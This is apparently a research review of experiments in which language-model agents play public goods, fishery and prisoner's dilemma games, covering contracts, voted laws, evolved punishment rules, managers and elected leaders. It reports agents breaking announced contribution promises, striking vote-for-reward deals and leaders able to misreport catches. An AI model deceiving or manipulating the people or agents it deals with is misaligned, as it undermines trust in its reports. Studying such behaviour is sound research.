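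| Reputation, with only partners' own records shown | 17% | 32% |
| Repetition | 33% | 59% |
| Mediation | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 88% | 80% |

In the repeated game, the same players stay together and each round has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, so backward induction doesn't apply. The game lasts five rounds on average. If everyone contributes until somebody free-rides and then stops contributing for good, a player who keeps contributing can expect 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 points. A player who free-rides at once can expect 6 points, 2 from the first round and 1 from each of the four that follow on average. Contributing is then in a selfish player's interest, but the agents did so only a third of the time.

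In the reputation setting, agents meet new partners every round and see what those partners did before. In theory, it also helps to know whom those partners were playing with. Without that information, a player who enforced a norm by refusing to contribute alongside a known free-rider looks like an ordinary free-rider. But the models did worse when they had this information. They may have had trouble with the longer histories, and showing fewer past rounds also tended to help.

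With mediation, agents can delegate their decision to a third party that has published its plan. A good plan contributes for everyone if all players delegate and for nobody otherwise, so players who delegate can't be exploited. With a contract, players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does. In both cases, every agent proposes a design, the agents vote, and they play under the winning design. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a sound mediator, which is one reason contracts did better.

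A contract, like a fine, works by taking money from free-riders. Suppose the three players agree that each contributor collects 0.3 points from each of the others. If everyone contributes, the payments cancel out and each player earns 1.5. A lone free-rider would earn 2 points from the game but pay the others 0.6, leaving 1.4. With any payment above 0.25, a player earns more by contributing, whatever the others do.

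Unlike a voluntary fine, the contract binds everyone before they contribute, so the threat is credible even among selfish players in a single round. Its payments go to the contributors, who end up with 1.3 points each instead of 1 when the third player free-rides, whereas each punishment token in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game destroys 4 tokens. The contract also avoids second-order free-riding, in which players leave enforcement to others, because the experimenter's program enforces it at no charge. Groups relying on peer punishment have no such outside enforcer. The study did not include fines, so it cannot show how much better contracts are.

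Contracts can also leave the total unchanged but divide it unevenly. Claude averaged 0.846 points under contracts in the public goods game, less than it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.776. The estimate for Claude is very uncertain because the team ran each combination of models only three times. The team describes Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games.

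### Told to be selfish or collective

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned more. This switching strengthened whatever behaviour the rules rewarded. When the six agents started with equal shares, contributions in the public goods game rose from 33 to 99 per cent under repetition and fell from 3 per cent to zero without any mechanism.

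Populations of hundreds fared worse, even though they played repeated games. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in advance. The prompt asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy, with four synonyms for each so that the results wouldn't depend on a single word. The model described its strategy in words, then turned it into a short program that played all 20 rounds. Each model wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for each of three games: a public goods game, a commons game, and one in which a disaster follows unless enough players contribute.

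The programs received only the number of players who had cooperated in the last round. They could respond to a free-rider by withholding their own contributions, but this would hurt every other member too. The public goods game doubles the pot, so the return per token is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. In either group, a free-rider earns 1 point more per round than a contributor.

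Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the groups earned little. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the two or three players could see what each of the others had done, so a player who stopped cooperating after a defection put pressure on the defector. In a group of 64 where players can't tell who did what, one player's withdrawal probably changes nobody's mind. A fine aimed at one free-rider would add the most in such a group.

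Each of the three models in the experiment wrote both collective and selfish strategies, so the same model can supply cooperators or free-riders depending on its user. But the models carried out the same instruction differently. In all three games, Gemini's collective and selfish strategies were more alike than the other two models' were, and groups made up of one model's strategies earned very different amounts depending on the model. A model's disposition therefore shapes how it interprets a request for a cooperative strategy, but it offers little protection against free-riding when users can ask for a selfish strategy and earn more by doing so.

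Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured tendency to cooperate depended heavily on the setting. In Affonso's repeated games, where the prompt contained only the rules, the history and a question, it cooperated in the first round every time. In the single-round games, where it was instructed to maximise its own points, it almost always defected. Nobody has varied the instruction and the number of rounds separately for this model, so either could explain the difference.

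### Longer records of the game

The amount of history in the prompt can also turn a cooperative model into a free-rider. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven openly available models in four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. Each group had two or three copies of one model. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents to aim for long-term rewards and to reason before choosing, and that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

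With no history, the agents almost never cooperated in the public goods and trust games. Cooperation typically peaked when they saw five or fewer past rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while it stayed at 95 per cent or higher in the other ten. Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate in the public goods game, for example, fell from 82.6 per cent with two visible rounds to 45.8 per cent with 80. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed their agents five rounds, which may be close to the history length that most favours cooperation.

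Much of the drop in cooperation came from the content of the record. When the team replaced the history with invented rounds of cooperation but kept the prompt the same length, cooperation largely recovered. The researchers suggest that one defection provokes another and that both then stay in the record for dozens of rounds. Fines in a repeated game would enter the same record, so a long memory could also prolong conflict over them.

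Cooperation often declined less as the history grew when the team removed the instruction to reason explicitly. The content of the reasoning mattered too. The team gave one model, Mistral-7B, extra training on written reasoning about long-term benefits, taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history visible, its cooperation rose by between 14.7 and 79.3 percentage points in the four games, including three that the training examples did not cover. However, 98 per cent of those examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned that conclusion along with the reasoning style, which weakens the evidence that the style itself raised cooperation.

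### Whether the models understand the payoffs

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, used a harmony game to test whether models can identify the choice that earns more points. In this game, cooperating earns a player more than defecting whatever the partner does, so an agent that understands the payoffs and tries to maximize its own points should always cooperate.

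The reasoning models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, did so almost without exception. The conventional models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were less consistent, which suggests that they were partly responding to the partner's apparent character instead of the payoffs. The same tendency may explain some of the cooperation that earlier studies reported in conventional models. However, the check tests whether a model understands a simple game, and a model could pass it and still miscalculate the return per token in a group whose size changes.

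The main experiment was a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, so every model faced the same behaviour. The partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation, played a generous or an exploitative strategy, and showed a computer-generated face after each round. For example, a cooperative partner smiled after mutual cooperation, while a competitive one smiled after exploiting the model. Each model played 702 games.

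The partner's strategy, reputation and facial expression all affected the conventional models, with strategy generally having the largest effect and expression the smallest. Across the players, cooperation averaged 54.6 per cent with cooperative expressions and 43.6 per cent with competitive ones. The reasoning models relied more on strategy and reputation, and responded to expressions only under some conditions. In the last round, some kept cooperating and others systematically defected, much as in Affonso's games. Reasoning models of this generation therefore respond more to how a partner plays, which can support cooperation with a partner who deserves it.

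### Does reasoning cause free-riding?

De Melo and colleagues cannot attribute these differences to reasoning alone because, as they point out, the two generations also differ in training data, size and safety training. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* has the same problem. In its game, which paid nothing until the group had invested enough, Qwen2.5-7B free-rode and Llama3-8B cooperated. The paper attributes this to Qwen's stronger reasoning, but the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

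A causal test of reasoning has to compare the same model with and without it. Affonso's data include two such pairs, plus DeepSeek V3 and R1, which share a base model but had different training afterwards. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Models | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% (36.5–43.1) | 39.3% (36.0–42.6) |
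| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% (26.0–31.0) | 26.5% (24.1–28.9) |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 31.0% (27.8–34.3) | 36.6% (33.5–39.8) |

Turning on reasoning made no clear difference to how often Claude or Gemini cooperated. It did change how they played, since scores in games that test strategic depth rose in all three pairs. The cooperation rates are averages over ten games, so opposite effects in different games could cancel out, but if reasoning generally led models to free-ride, the averages should still have fallen.

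In the single-round games of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash, another model tested with and without reasoning, defected almost every time in both versions. Because it rarely cooperated even without reasoning, this comparison can't show whether reasoning reduces cooperation.

Reasoning did reduce cooperation in other tests that held the model fixed. It often did so in *The Memory Curse*. In Li and Shirado's single-round game, it sharply reduced cooperation by GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B but hardly changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The effect of reasoning thus depends on the model, and probably on whether there is a good argument for defecting in the game.

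Like the o3-mini runs at different levels of effort, these fixed-model tests don't show the effect of training a model to reason. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train nearly all models on reasoning written by earlier ones, which could explain why newer models free-ride even when they answer directly. The comparison between DeepSeek's R1 and V3 comes closest to testing the training itself, but the results conflict. R1 cooperated more than V3 in Affonso's games but contributed less in Li and Shirado's. None of these experiments turns reasoning on and off in the same repeated public goods game both with and without fines, so they can't show whether reasoning changes how much a group gains from sanctions.

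## Agents that write and vote on their own penalties

In nearly all the games so far, the experimenter decided which sanctions existed and what they cost. In two studies from 2026, the agents wrote the rules themselves, including any penalties, and voted on them. One study used a public goods game, and the other extended a commons game called GovSim.

### GovSim and its fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the basis for many later commons experiments with language models. Five agents running on the same model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately decide how much to catch. The program then reveals everyone's catch, the agents discuss it freely, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. A game lasts up to 12 months. From a full lake, the group can take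 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, indefinitely.

In the original experiments, which used models that are now old, only the largest models ever sustained the resource to the end of a run, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery game with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months in every run, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama, Mistral and Qwen models emptied the lake within about two months. These results are compatible with the earlier figure because Piatti and colleagues also used two other scenarios, about pasture and pollution.

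Much of the failure came from not anticipating how catches would affect the stock. When the prompt stated how much the group could take before the stock would shrink, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini also lasted 12 months. Discussion helped too in mixed groups, where a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons in the first month agreed to 10 after a DeepSeek-V3 agent objected. Groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents always survived, but groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents survived in only one run in three. The agents could complain about overfishing but had no way to penalise it.

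### Voted rules and evolved rules

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules that agents voted on with rules that an outside search produced. Six agents played a public goods game, all running GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI. Each agent received 10 tokens a round for 40 rounds, and the multiplier on contributions was 1.5. An agent could spend up to 3 tokens a round on punishing another, and each token spent took 3 from the target. Every ten rounds, an "overseer" built into the program eliminated the agent with the least accumulated wealth, so two of the six survived.

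The team played ten games under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules beyond those of the game. In the second, they started with an empty list of rules, and every ten rounds each agent could propose up to two changes, which needed a majority vote to pass. The team calls this deliberation, but the agents voted without discussing the proposals because the team had switched off the debate stage.

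The third condition used rules from an evolutionary search. A program had GPT-OSS-120B repeatedly rewrite a list of rules, ran a full game with each new version, and built on the versions that scored best. The team then gave the finished list to new groups, which could not change it. Its three rules required agents to contribute all 10 tokens each round, announce that they would do so, and spend one token to punish anyone who had contributed less in the previous round.

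The team scored each game with the formula

$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C,$$

where $P$ is the agents' average wealth as a share of what full contribution would bring, $V$ is the share of agents that survive and $C$ measures conflict. Groups with the evolved rules scored 0.472, groups with voted rules 0.376 and groups with no rules 0.336. The overseer fixed $V$ at one-third, so the differences come only from wealth and conflict.

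The ranking changed when the team lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that the group lost a quarter of a token for each token contributed. Voted rules scored 0.536, and no rules scored 0.513. The evolved rules came last at 0.477, but the team had not adapted them to the new multiplier.

### What the agents contributed and how much they punished

Niranjani and colleagues don't report contributions or punishment for each condition, but we can work both out from their scores. Let $X$ be the tokens that all agents contribute over a game, $K$ the punishment tokens they spend and $m$ the multiplier. Six agents play the first ten rounds, five the next ten, then four, then three, so they receive 1,800 tokens in total. Their combined wealth, including what eliminated agents had when they left, is

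$$W = 1800 + (m-1)X - 4K.$$

The score uses $P = W/2400m$, where 2,400$m$ is the number of tokens that six agents would earn by contributing everything for all 40 rounds. Because of the eliminations, a group that always contributes in full and never punishes reaches only $P = 0.75$, which gives a score of 0.475. The groups with the evolved rules scored almost exactly 0.475.

The paper defines conflict in two ways, as free-riding within a team and as the share of all tokens spent on punishment. The data fit the second definition. At a multiplier of 1.0, contributing doesn't change the group's total, so only punishment can lower $P$. The punishment spending implied by $P$ then matches the amount implied by the conflict term in the score, at 58 tokens per game without rules and 11 with voted rules. The paper's captions list conflict as zero in every run, which cannot be right.

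The next table shows the results of the calculation for the 90 games in which the team varied the multiplier. These include a new set at 1.5, with scores close to those of the first set. At 1.0, the scores don't show how much the agents contributed.

| Multiplier | Rules | Score | Implied contribution, of 10 | Implied punishment tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 0.332 | 1.4 | 55 |
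| 1.5 | Voted | 0.380 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 1.5 | Evolved | 0.470 | 9.7 | 3 |
| 1.0 | None | 0.422 | – | 58 |
| 1.0 | Voted | 0.465 | – | 11 |
| 1.0 | Evolved | 0.475 | – | 0 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.513 | 0.1 | 72 |
| 0.75 | Voted | 0.536 | 3.5 | 16 |
| 0.75 | Evolved | 0.477 | 9.7 | 1 |

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that voted rules adapt to the incentives of the game, while evolved rules cannot. But agents with voted rules contributed about 3.5 tokens whether contributing helped the group or, at a multiplier of 0.75, harmed it. At 0.75, they scored better than agents without rules, despite contributing more, because they punished each other much less. Niranjani and colleagues write that the agents could see the actual multiplier, but the prompt printed in the paper gives it as 1.5 in fixed text. If the prompt didn't change, the agents had no reason to adjust.

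The agents without rules hardly contributed but punished the most, even at a multiplier of 0.75, where punishing free-riders makes no sense for the group. The overseer is a likely explanation, because agents risk elimination for being the poorest. Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so each token an agent contributes puts it one token further behind every other player, whatever the multiplier. Each punishment token takes 1 token from the sender and 3 from the target, so an agent close to elimination can save itself by making a rival poorer than itself. The results may not carry over to groups without this risk of elimination.

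### Obeying a rule to punish

The evolved rules raised contributions almost to the maximum, and Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of their advantage to punishment. Yet agents with these rules almost never punished, because almost everyone contributed in full. The threat of punishment may have worked, as it did with people in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, or the agents may have just obeyed the first rule, which told them to contribute 10 tokens.

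The games at a multiplier of 0.75 suggest that agents contributed because they were obeying the rule rather than avoiding punishment. In the last ten rounds, three agents remain, and one that keeps its 10 tokens instead of contributing them gains 7.5. If the other two each spend one token to punish it, as the rule prescribes, it loses only 6, which is too little to deter it. Yet the agents must have kept contributing, because their average for the whole game was 9.7 tokens and could not have exceeded 8.3 if they had all stopped for those ten rounds.

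The evolved punishment rule is a useful instruction that a search program found and that the agents may have been ready to follow. It is not evidence that they are inclined to punish free-riders. The team did not test a version of the evolved list without the rule, so it is unclear how much the rule adds.

### Penalties without an enforcer

In 30 games with voting, ten in each of three environments, no agent proposed costly peer-to-peer punishment, which Niranjani and colleagues define as a rule instructing an agent to give up some of its own payoff to reduce another agent's. They suggest this is because a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members.

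That explanation doesn't fit the rules the agents adopted. By the team's count, 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of administrative penalty, imposed by the overseer or the system rather than by a fellow agent. One rule took 5 per cent from anyone who contributed less than a set amount. Others cut the resource share of agents that fell short of a minimum, or provided for automatic deduction of the missing tokens. These rules sanction members, but the agents didn't require members to pay for imposing the sanctions. Such a provision would have raised the problem of second-order free-riding.

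The program never carried out these penalties. The overseer's only action was to eliminate the poorest agent every ten rounds, so a voted rule was only text in later prompts. The agents' rules relied on an enforcer that didn't exist, which may be why they raised contributions to only 3.5 tokens.

The agents also had fewer cues to propose peer punishment than the search program did. The printed prompt for proposing rules does not mention that agents can punish one another. The prompt for the search lists the punishment action with its price and effect, and a further prompt is for assessing whether a set of rules helps to resist free-riding and uses punishment strategically. In one of the three environments, a trading game, agents could not pay to punish, so ten of the 30 games provide no evidence on whether agents avoid peer punishment. In another, agents could attack or steal from each other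 on a grid, which is only loosely comparable. The ten public goods games are the most relevant evidence, and nine of them produced administrative penalties.

### Laws that run as programs

In the second study, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) extended GovSim so that agents could write laws as short computer programs. After each harvest, the five agents talk, and each may propose one law. The system tests every proposal on a copy of the game and sends faulty ones back to their proposers for repair. The agents then vote on each proposal based on a one-sentence summary and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority takes effect automatically and runs every round until the agents repeal it.

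A law can limit catches, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the game. By default, the system confiscates everything an agent catches above its limit, so even a simple catch limit carries a penalty. Members give up nothing to enforce a law, as with the contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' games.

Each agent needs 7 tons of fish per round. An agent that catches less and has no savings to make up the difference starves and is permanently eliminated. Rehm varied how many fish the lake could support. Under abundance, the lake could yield 50 tons a round, above the 35 that five agents need. Under moderate scarcity, the yield fell to 32.5 tons, and the group could survive only by saving some of the early surplus. Under severe scarcity, the yield fell to 28 tons, enough for only four agents.

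Rehm ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen series and Mistral, five times each in every condition. The table gives the share of the 40 runs in each condition that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. An agent removed by law does not count as having starved.

| Fish supply | Without self-government | With self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Moderate scarcity | 5.0% | 5.0% |
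| Severe scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance is promising but uncertain. It is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after Rehm's correction for six comparisons (p = 0.211). It also varies by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successful runs to four out of five, which is almost half of the net gain, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run with or without laws.

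### Drafting removals and voting them down

Under severe scarcity, a group with no reserves has to lose a member or let someone starve. Rehm found that agents often drafted laws to remove members but rarely passed them. In the main experiment, agents made 2,171 valid proposals across the three supply levels and enacted 531.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
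| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the affected agents named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that the agents wrote laws that would have saved the group and then rejected them, but some of those laws were poor remedies. Under severe scarcity, a full lake could still feed four of the five agents, yet 91 of the 118 proposals that named agents for immediate removal would have removed at least two at once, often including the agent that made the proposal. Removing more than one may have been necessary later in a game, when the agents had overfished. Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four agents, three of whom had voted for it, and the remaining agent survived to the end.

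Passing more removal laws didn't guarantee survival either. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every removal law took effect, but only 15.0 per cent of runs under severe scarcity succeeded. That agent also enacted fewer laws in total than the voting groups did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

Switching on extended reasoning had a larger effect. The share of runs that succeeded rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and the share of proposals that passed from 23.6 to 62.0 per cent. Catch limits passed 86.5 per cent of the time, up from 32.9. Reasoning made agents more willing to bind themselves and others, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it generally weakens enforcement. But the success rate overstates how well the groups did, because all 11 successful runs had removed members by law. Fifteen of the 40 runs reached the final round, including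 those in which some agents starved, with about two agents left on average.

A common treasury that started with 100 tons raised the success rate by the same amount. Five agents need 420 tons over 12 rounds, and the lake can supply at most 364 under severe scarcity, so the reserve more than covers the shortfall, though the agents still had to pass laws to distribute it. This approach was also far less brutal, with all five agents alive at the end of ten of the 11 successful runs.

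### Why the removals failed

To test what made voters reject removal, Rehm took a law from one of the games and varied when it took effect and whether the ballot named the affected agent. Agents from all eight models voted on each version.

| When the removal happens | Agent not named | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 15.0% in favour | 9.3% in favour |
| Later, if the stock falls to 10 tons | 55.0% in favour | 33.0% in favour |

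Delay mattered more than anonymity. Voters seemed to notice the delayed removal, since two-thirds of them mentioned it in their stated reasons in an earlier round of the same test. Naming the agent at risk lowered support for a delayed removal by 38.6 percentage points when that agent was the voter, but by only 5.5 points when it was another agent.

Removals in these games are often not punishments in the usual sense, because some laws chose whom to remove by position in a list or by time in the game rather than by how much an agent had overfished. In a separate test with a fixed law, Rehm told voters that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning, neither of which the proposal met. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 10 points when he told them that the removed agent would die. The models seem to object more to the lack of due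 process than to the harm. Their rejection of arbitrary removals is therefore weak evidence that they would refuse to sanction a free-rider.

A rule against free-riding is more like the delayed removal, which won a majority, than the immediate one, because a group voting to fine future free-riders usually doesn't know who will have to pay. The success of catch limits, which were enforced by automatic confiscation, suggests that agents accept such penalties fairly readily.

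### Do agents avoid proposing sanctions or adopting them?

In the studies by Niranjani and colleagues and by Rehm, agents proposed and adopted penalties that an authority or a program would impose. The studies therefore don't show a general reluctance at either the proposal stage, where Niranjani and colleagues place it, or the vote, where Rehm places it. But in the games with GPT-OSS-120B, agents did not propose that members pay to punish one another, and with eight other models, they rejected most laws that would have removed members.

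Rehm's study can't show whether agents would vote for peer punishment, because the program enforced their laws at no cost to them and they had no need for it. The study by Niranjani and colleagues can't either, because no peer-punishment rule reached a vote. An experimenter could settle the question by putting the evolved punishment rule on the agents' ballot in some games and, in others, reminding the agents before they make proposals that they can punish one another. If the reminded agents proposed the rule but voted it down, the obstacle would be adoption rather than proposal.

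Whether agents propose sanctions probably depends on the model. In Rehm's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 126 laws that could remove members, while GPT-5.4 Nano proposed none and made only nine proposals of any kind in 15 games. With extended reasoning on, GPT-5.4 Nano proposed 39 removal laws in five games and passed 29 of them. So if one model proposes no sanctions, as happened in the games with GPT-OSS-120B, other models still might, and so might the same model with a different reasoning setting.

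## Managers, elected leaders and reporting systems as enforcers

When only one agent can impose fines, it can't leave the fining to others. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) notes that central sanctioning power can prevent this second-order free-riding in large human groups, but that a ruler with such power has to be accountable. A single enforcer bears the whole cost of sanctioning, and no other agent can step in if it fines the wrong agents or none at all.

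### A manager with fines and rewards

The most detailed test with language models is *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Five agents play for 20 rounds with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6, so an agent gets back 0.32 of each token it contributes. In most versions, one agent is the manager and sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on fines and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on a fine takes 3 from the target, and each token spent on a reward gives the target 3. The prompt tells workers to maximise their own earnings.

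A worker gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20, so the manager can deter this with a fine that costs the manager 5 tokens and takes 15 from the worker. If the worker then contributes everything, the manager's share of the pot grows by 6.4 tokens a round, which is more than the fine cost. The budget covers two such fines a round, so the manager can't deter all four workers if they free-ride together.

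The reported earnings suggest that managers could fine and reward for free, although under the stated rules the manager pays out of its own earnings. Over 20 rounds, full contributions would earn each agent 240 tokens more than it was given. The largest possible rewards would add an average of 80 if the manager paid for them, or 120 if they were free. The maximum gain is therefore 320 tokens if the manager paid and 360 if it didn't, and groups managed by Claude gained 340. The printed instructions to managers also don't mention a charge. If fines and rewards were free, the study provides little evidence about whether an agent will pay to enforce.

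### How much the manager changed

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and most groups consisted of five copies of one model. An agent counts as cooperating in any round where it contributes anything, so giving one token counts as much as giving 20. Claude's cooperation rate in the baseline game was 100 per cent, but it gave only half its tokens.

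The table shows cooperation rates without a manager. The team ran the version without talk twice, once as the baseline and once in an experiment on communication.

| Model | Baseline, no talk | Mean contribution in the baseline, of 20 | No talk, second run | Public and private messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini | 96% | 12.0 | 55.5% | 93% |
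| DeepSeek | 64% | 8.44 | 97% | 100% |
| Grok | 16% | 1.52 | 4.5% | 95% |
| Qwen | 0% | 0 | 0% | 62% |

According to the paper's abstract, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16 to 100 per cent once a manager could punish it. But the groups with a manager could also talk, unlike the baseline groups. Talk alone raised Grok's rate to 95 per cent, so the manager added at most 5 points. Qwen reached 62 per cent with talk alone. When it also had a manager, it cooperated 56 to 76 per cent of the time in one experiment, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating. In another, which varied what agents were told about the other players, it cooperated 88.5 to 96.5 per cent of the time. The two runs without talk also differ by 33 points for DeepSeek and 40 for Gemini, so it is hard to tell how much a manager added for Qwen.

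Mixed groups give a fairer comparison, because they could talk both with and without a manager. The team formed six groups of five different models, each leaving out a different one of the six models. With an elected manager, all six groups cooperated 99 to 100 per cent of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by half a percentage point in the group that lacked Qwen and by 9 to 19.5 points in the others. When Qwen and Grok played together without a manager, both drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20. A manager therefore seems to help groups with reluctant members, although the team ran each unmanaged group only twice.

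The team concludes that peers can keep one defector in line without a manager, but not two. Its best example is a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, which cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time. The mixed group without Grok is a counterexample, because the group's cooperation fell by 13.5 points even though Qwen was the only habitual defector. Four Claude agents may be unusually good at getting a defector to cooperate.

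### What the managers did with their power

The paper shows more clearly how workers responded to having a manager than how managers used their fines. It does not compare the fines with what the targets had contributed, so it can't show whether managers fined free-riders, contributors or rivals. It describes Grok as a quiet manager that enforced through punishment alone, and GPT-4o as one that rarely used its budgets. Claude made deals and was the only model to warn of punishment in private messages. It sent 13 of these warnings, all of them during its campaigns to become manager.

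The team ranks the managers by what their groups earned, with Claude first, Grok second and GPT-4o fifth. This ranking partly reflects how much each manager gave in rewards. Each reward token adds at least 2 tokens to the group's total, so a manager that hands out its whole reward budget looks effective whether or not the workers contribute more. GPT-4o may rank low only because it gave few rewards.

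In another experiment, the team put a permanent manager running on one model in charge of four workers running on another. Claude and Grok workers cooperated 100 per cent of the time under any manager, and Qwen workers between 91 and 95 per cent. The team takes this as evidence that cooperation depends on the workers' model rather than the manager's. The evidence is unclear for Qwen workers, because their cooperation under Qwen managers had ranged from 56 to 96.5 per cent, so a manager running on another model may have helped them or made no difference. The manager did seem to affect how much workers gave, as Claude workers contributed 10.0 tokens under a Qwen manager and 19.9 under a Grok manager.

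The paper lists no fines or rewards for any of these pairings, but the managers probably did use their power to give rewards. Without rewards, five agents that contributed everything for 20 rounds would gain 1,200 tokens between them, and the group of Grok workers under Claude gained 1,520. Each pairing played only two games, so none of these differences is secure.

### Pay, secrecy and elections

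Paying the manager 5 tokens a round led agents to offer each other more deals in private messages. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered deals, at 20.0 and 12.0 per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round). With a salary, their rates rose to 23.8 and 26.0, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also made offers, at rates between 1.4 and 7.2. GPT-4o made none in either case. Agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals with traceable outcomes.

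The team's examples of these offers are mild, though it reads the offers as a sign of corruption. In one, a Claude agent asks for a vote and promises to reward agents that cooperate, as a good manager should. In another, a Qwen agent offers to contribute 10 tokens if its partner does the same. A manager that spared a free-rider in return for its vote would be a better sign of corruption, but the deal counts don't separate such cases from ordinary campaigning.

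The team also varied who could see the fines. In the transparent version, everyone saw each fine and the manager's reason for it. In the hidden version, only the target learned of the fine, and in the anonymous version, the target wasn't told who had imposed it or why. The team measured how often agents contributed an amount clearly different from what they had announced. For Grok, this rate rose from 0 per cent with transparent fines to 2.6 per cent with hidden fines and 4.3 per cent with anonymous ones. For Claude, it rose from 0 to 2.0 per cent with anonymous fines, while Qwen stayed near 21 per cent throughout. These changes are small and come from five games per setting. Because the measure covers only broken promises about contributions, it doesn't show whether managers fined less fairly when their fines were less visible.

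Even the transparent version gives workers little protection. They see the fine and the stated reason but not the target's contribution, so a manager could accuse a full contributor of free-riding, and the other workers would have only the victim's denial as evidence against the charge.

Elections every five rounds gave agents a chance to remove a bad manager, but they rarely replaced the incumbent. Groups made up of a single model kept the incumbent in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced it in 4 of 48. The team attributes this to the voting rule, which lets the incumbent win with the largest share of votes when several challengers split the opposition. The mixed groups may also have had little reason to change managers, since they were cooperating almost all the time. To test whether elections correct abuse, an experimenter would have to install a manager that fines contributors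 and see whether the workers vote it out.

### Leaders who cannot fine

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, found that voters can tell good candidates from bad ones when the candidates differ. They extended GovSim's fishing game to eight agents and six rounds. A leader proposes a policy before each harvest. Afterwards, only the leader sees what everyone caught, and it reports to the group, truthfully or not. It can persuade the others but can't fine them.

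The prompts gave the leaders different characters. Altruistic leaders put the group's catch ahead of their own, prosocial leaders valued both, individualistic leaders cared about their own catch, and competitive leaders also wanted the others to do badly. The voters had no such instructions. The table shows how long the fish lasted with GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged honesty.

| Leadership | Average rounds survived, of 6 | Games that lasted all 6 |
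|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0% |
| Permanent competitive leader | 1.1 | 0% |
| Permanent individualistic leader | 3.2 | 40% |
| Permanent altruistic leader | 5.2 | 80% |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 5.8 | 90% |
| Elected each round | 4.5 | 63% |

Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6 per cent longer than groups without leaders. Some of this gain may come from the candidates' personalities rather than the elections. Four of the eight agents in the elected groups were candidates with their own personalities, and the altruistic and prosocial ones usually took less than their sustainable share whether or not they won. The leaderless groups had no such agents. Running the same eight agents without an election would separate the effect of the personalities from that of the election.

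Replacing a permanent competitive leader with a prosocial one raised survival from about one round to nearly six, with no fines in either case. A leader's proposals and reports can evidently matter a great deal to these agents. Groups that elected their leaders did worse than groups with a good permanent leader but much better than groups with a bad one. Voters mostly chose prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes, so the main benefit of elections was keeping the worst leaders out.

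### A ruler who can take more

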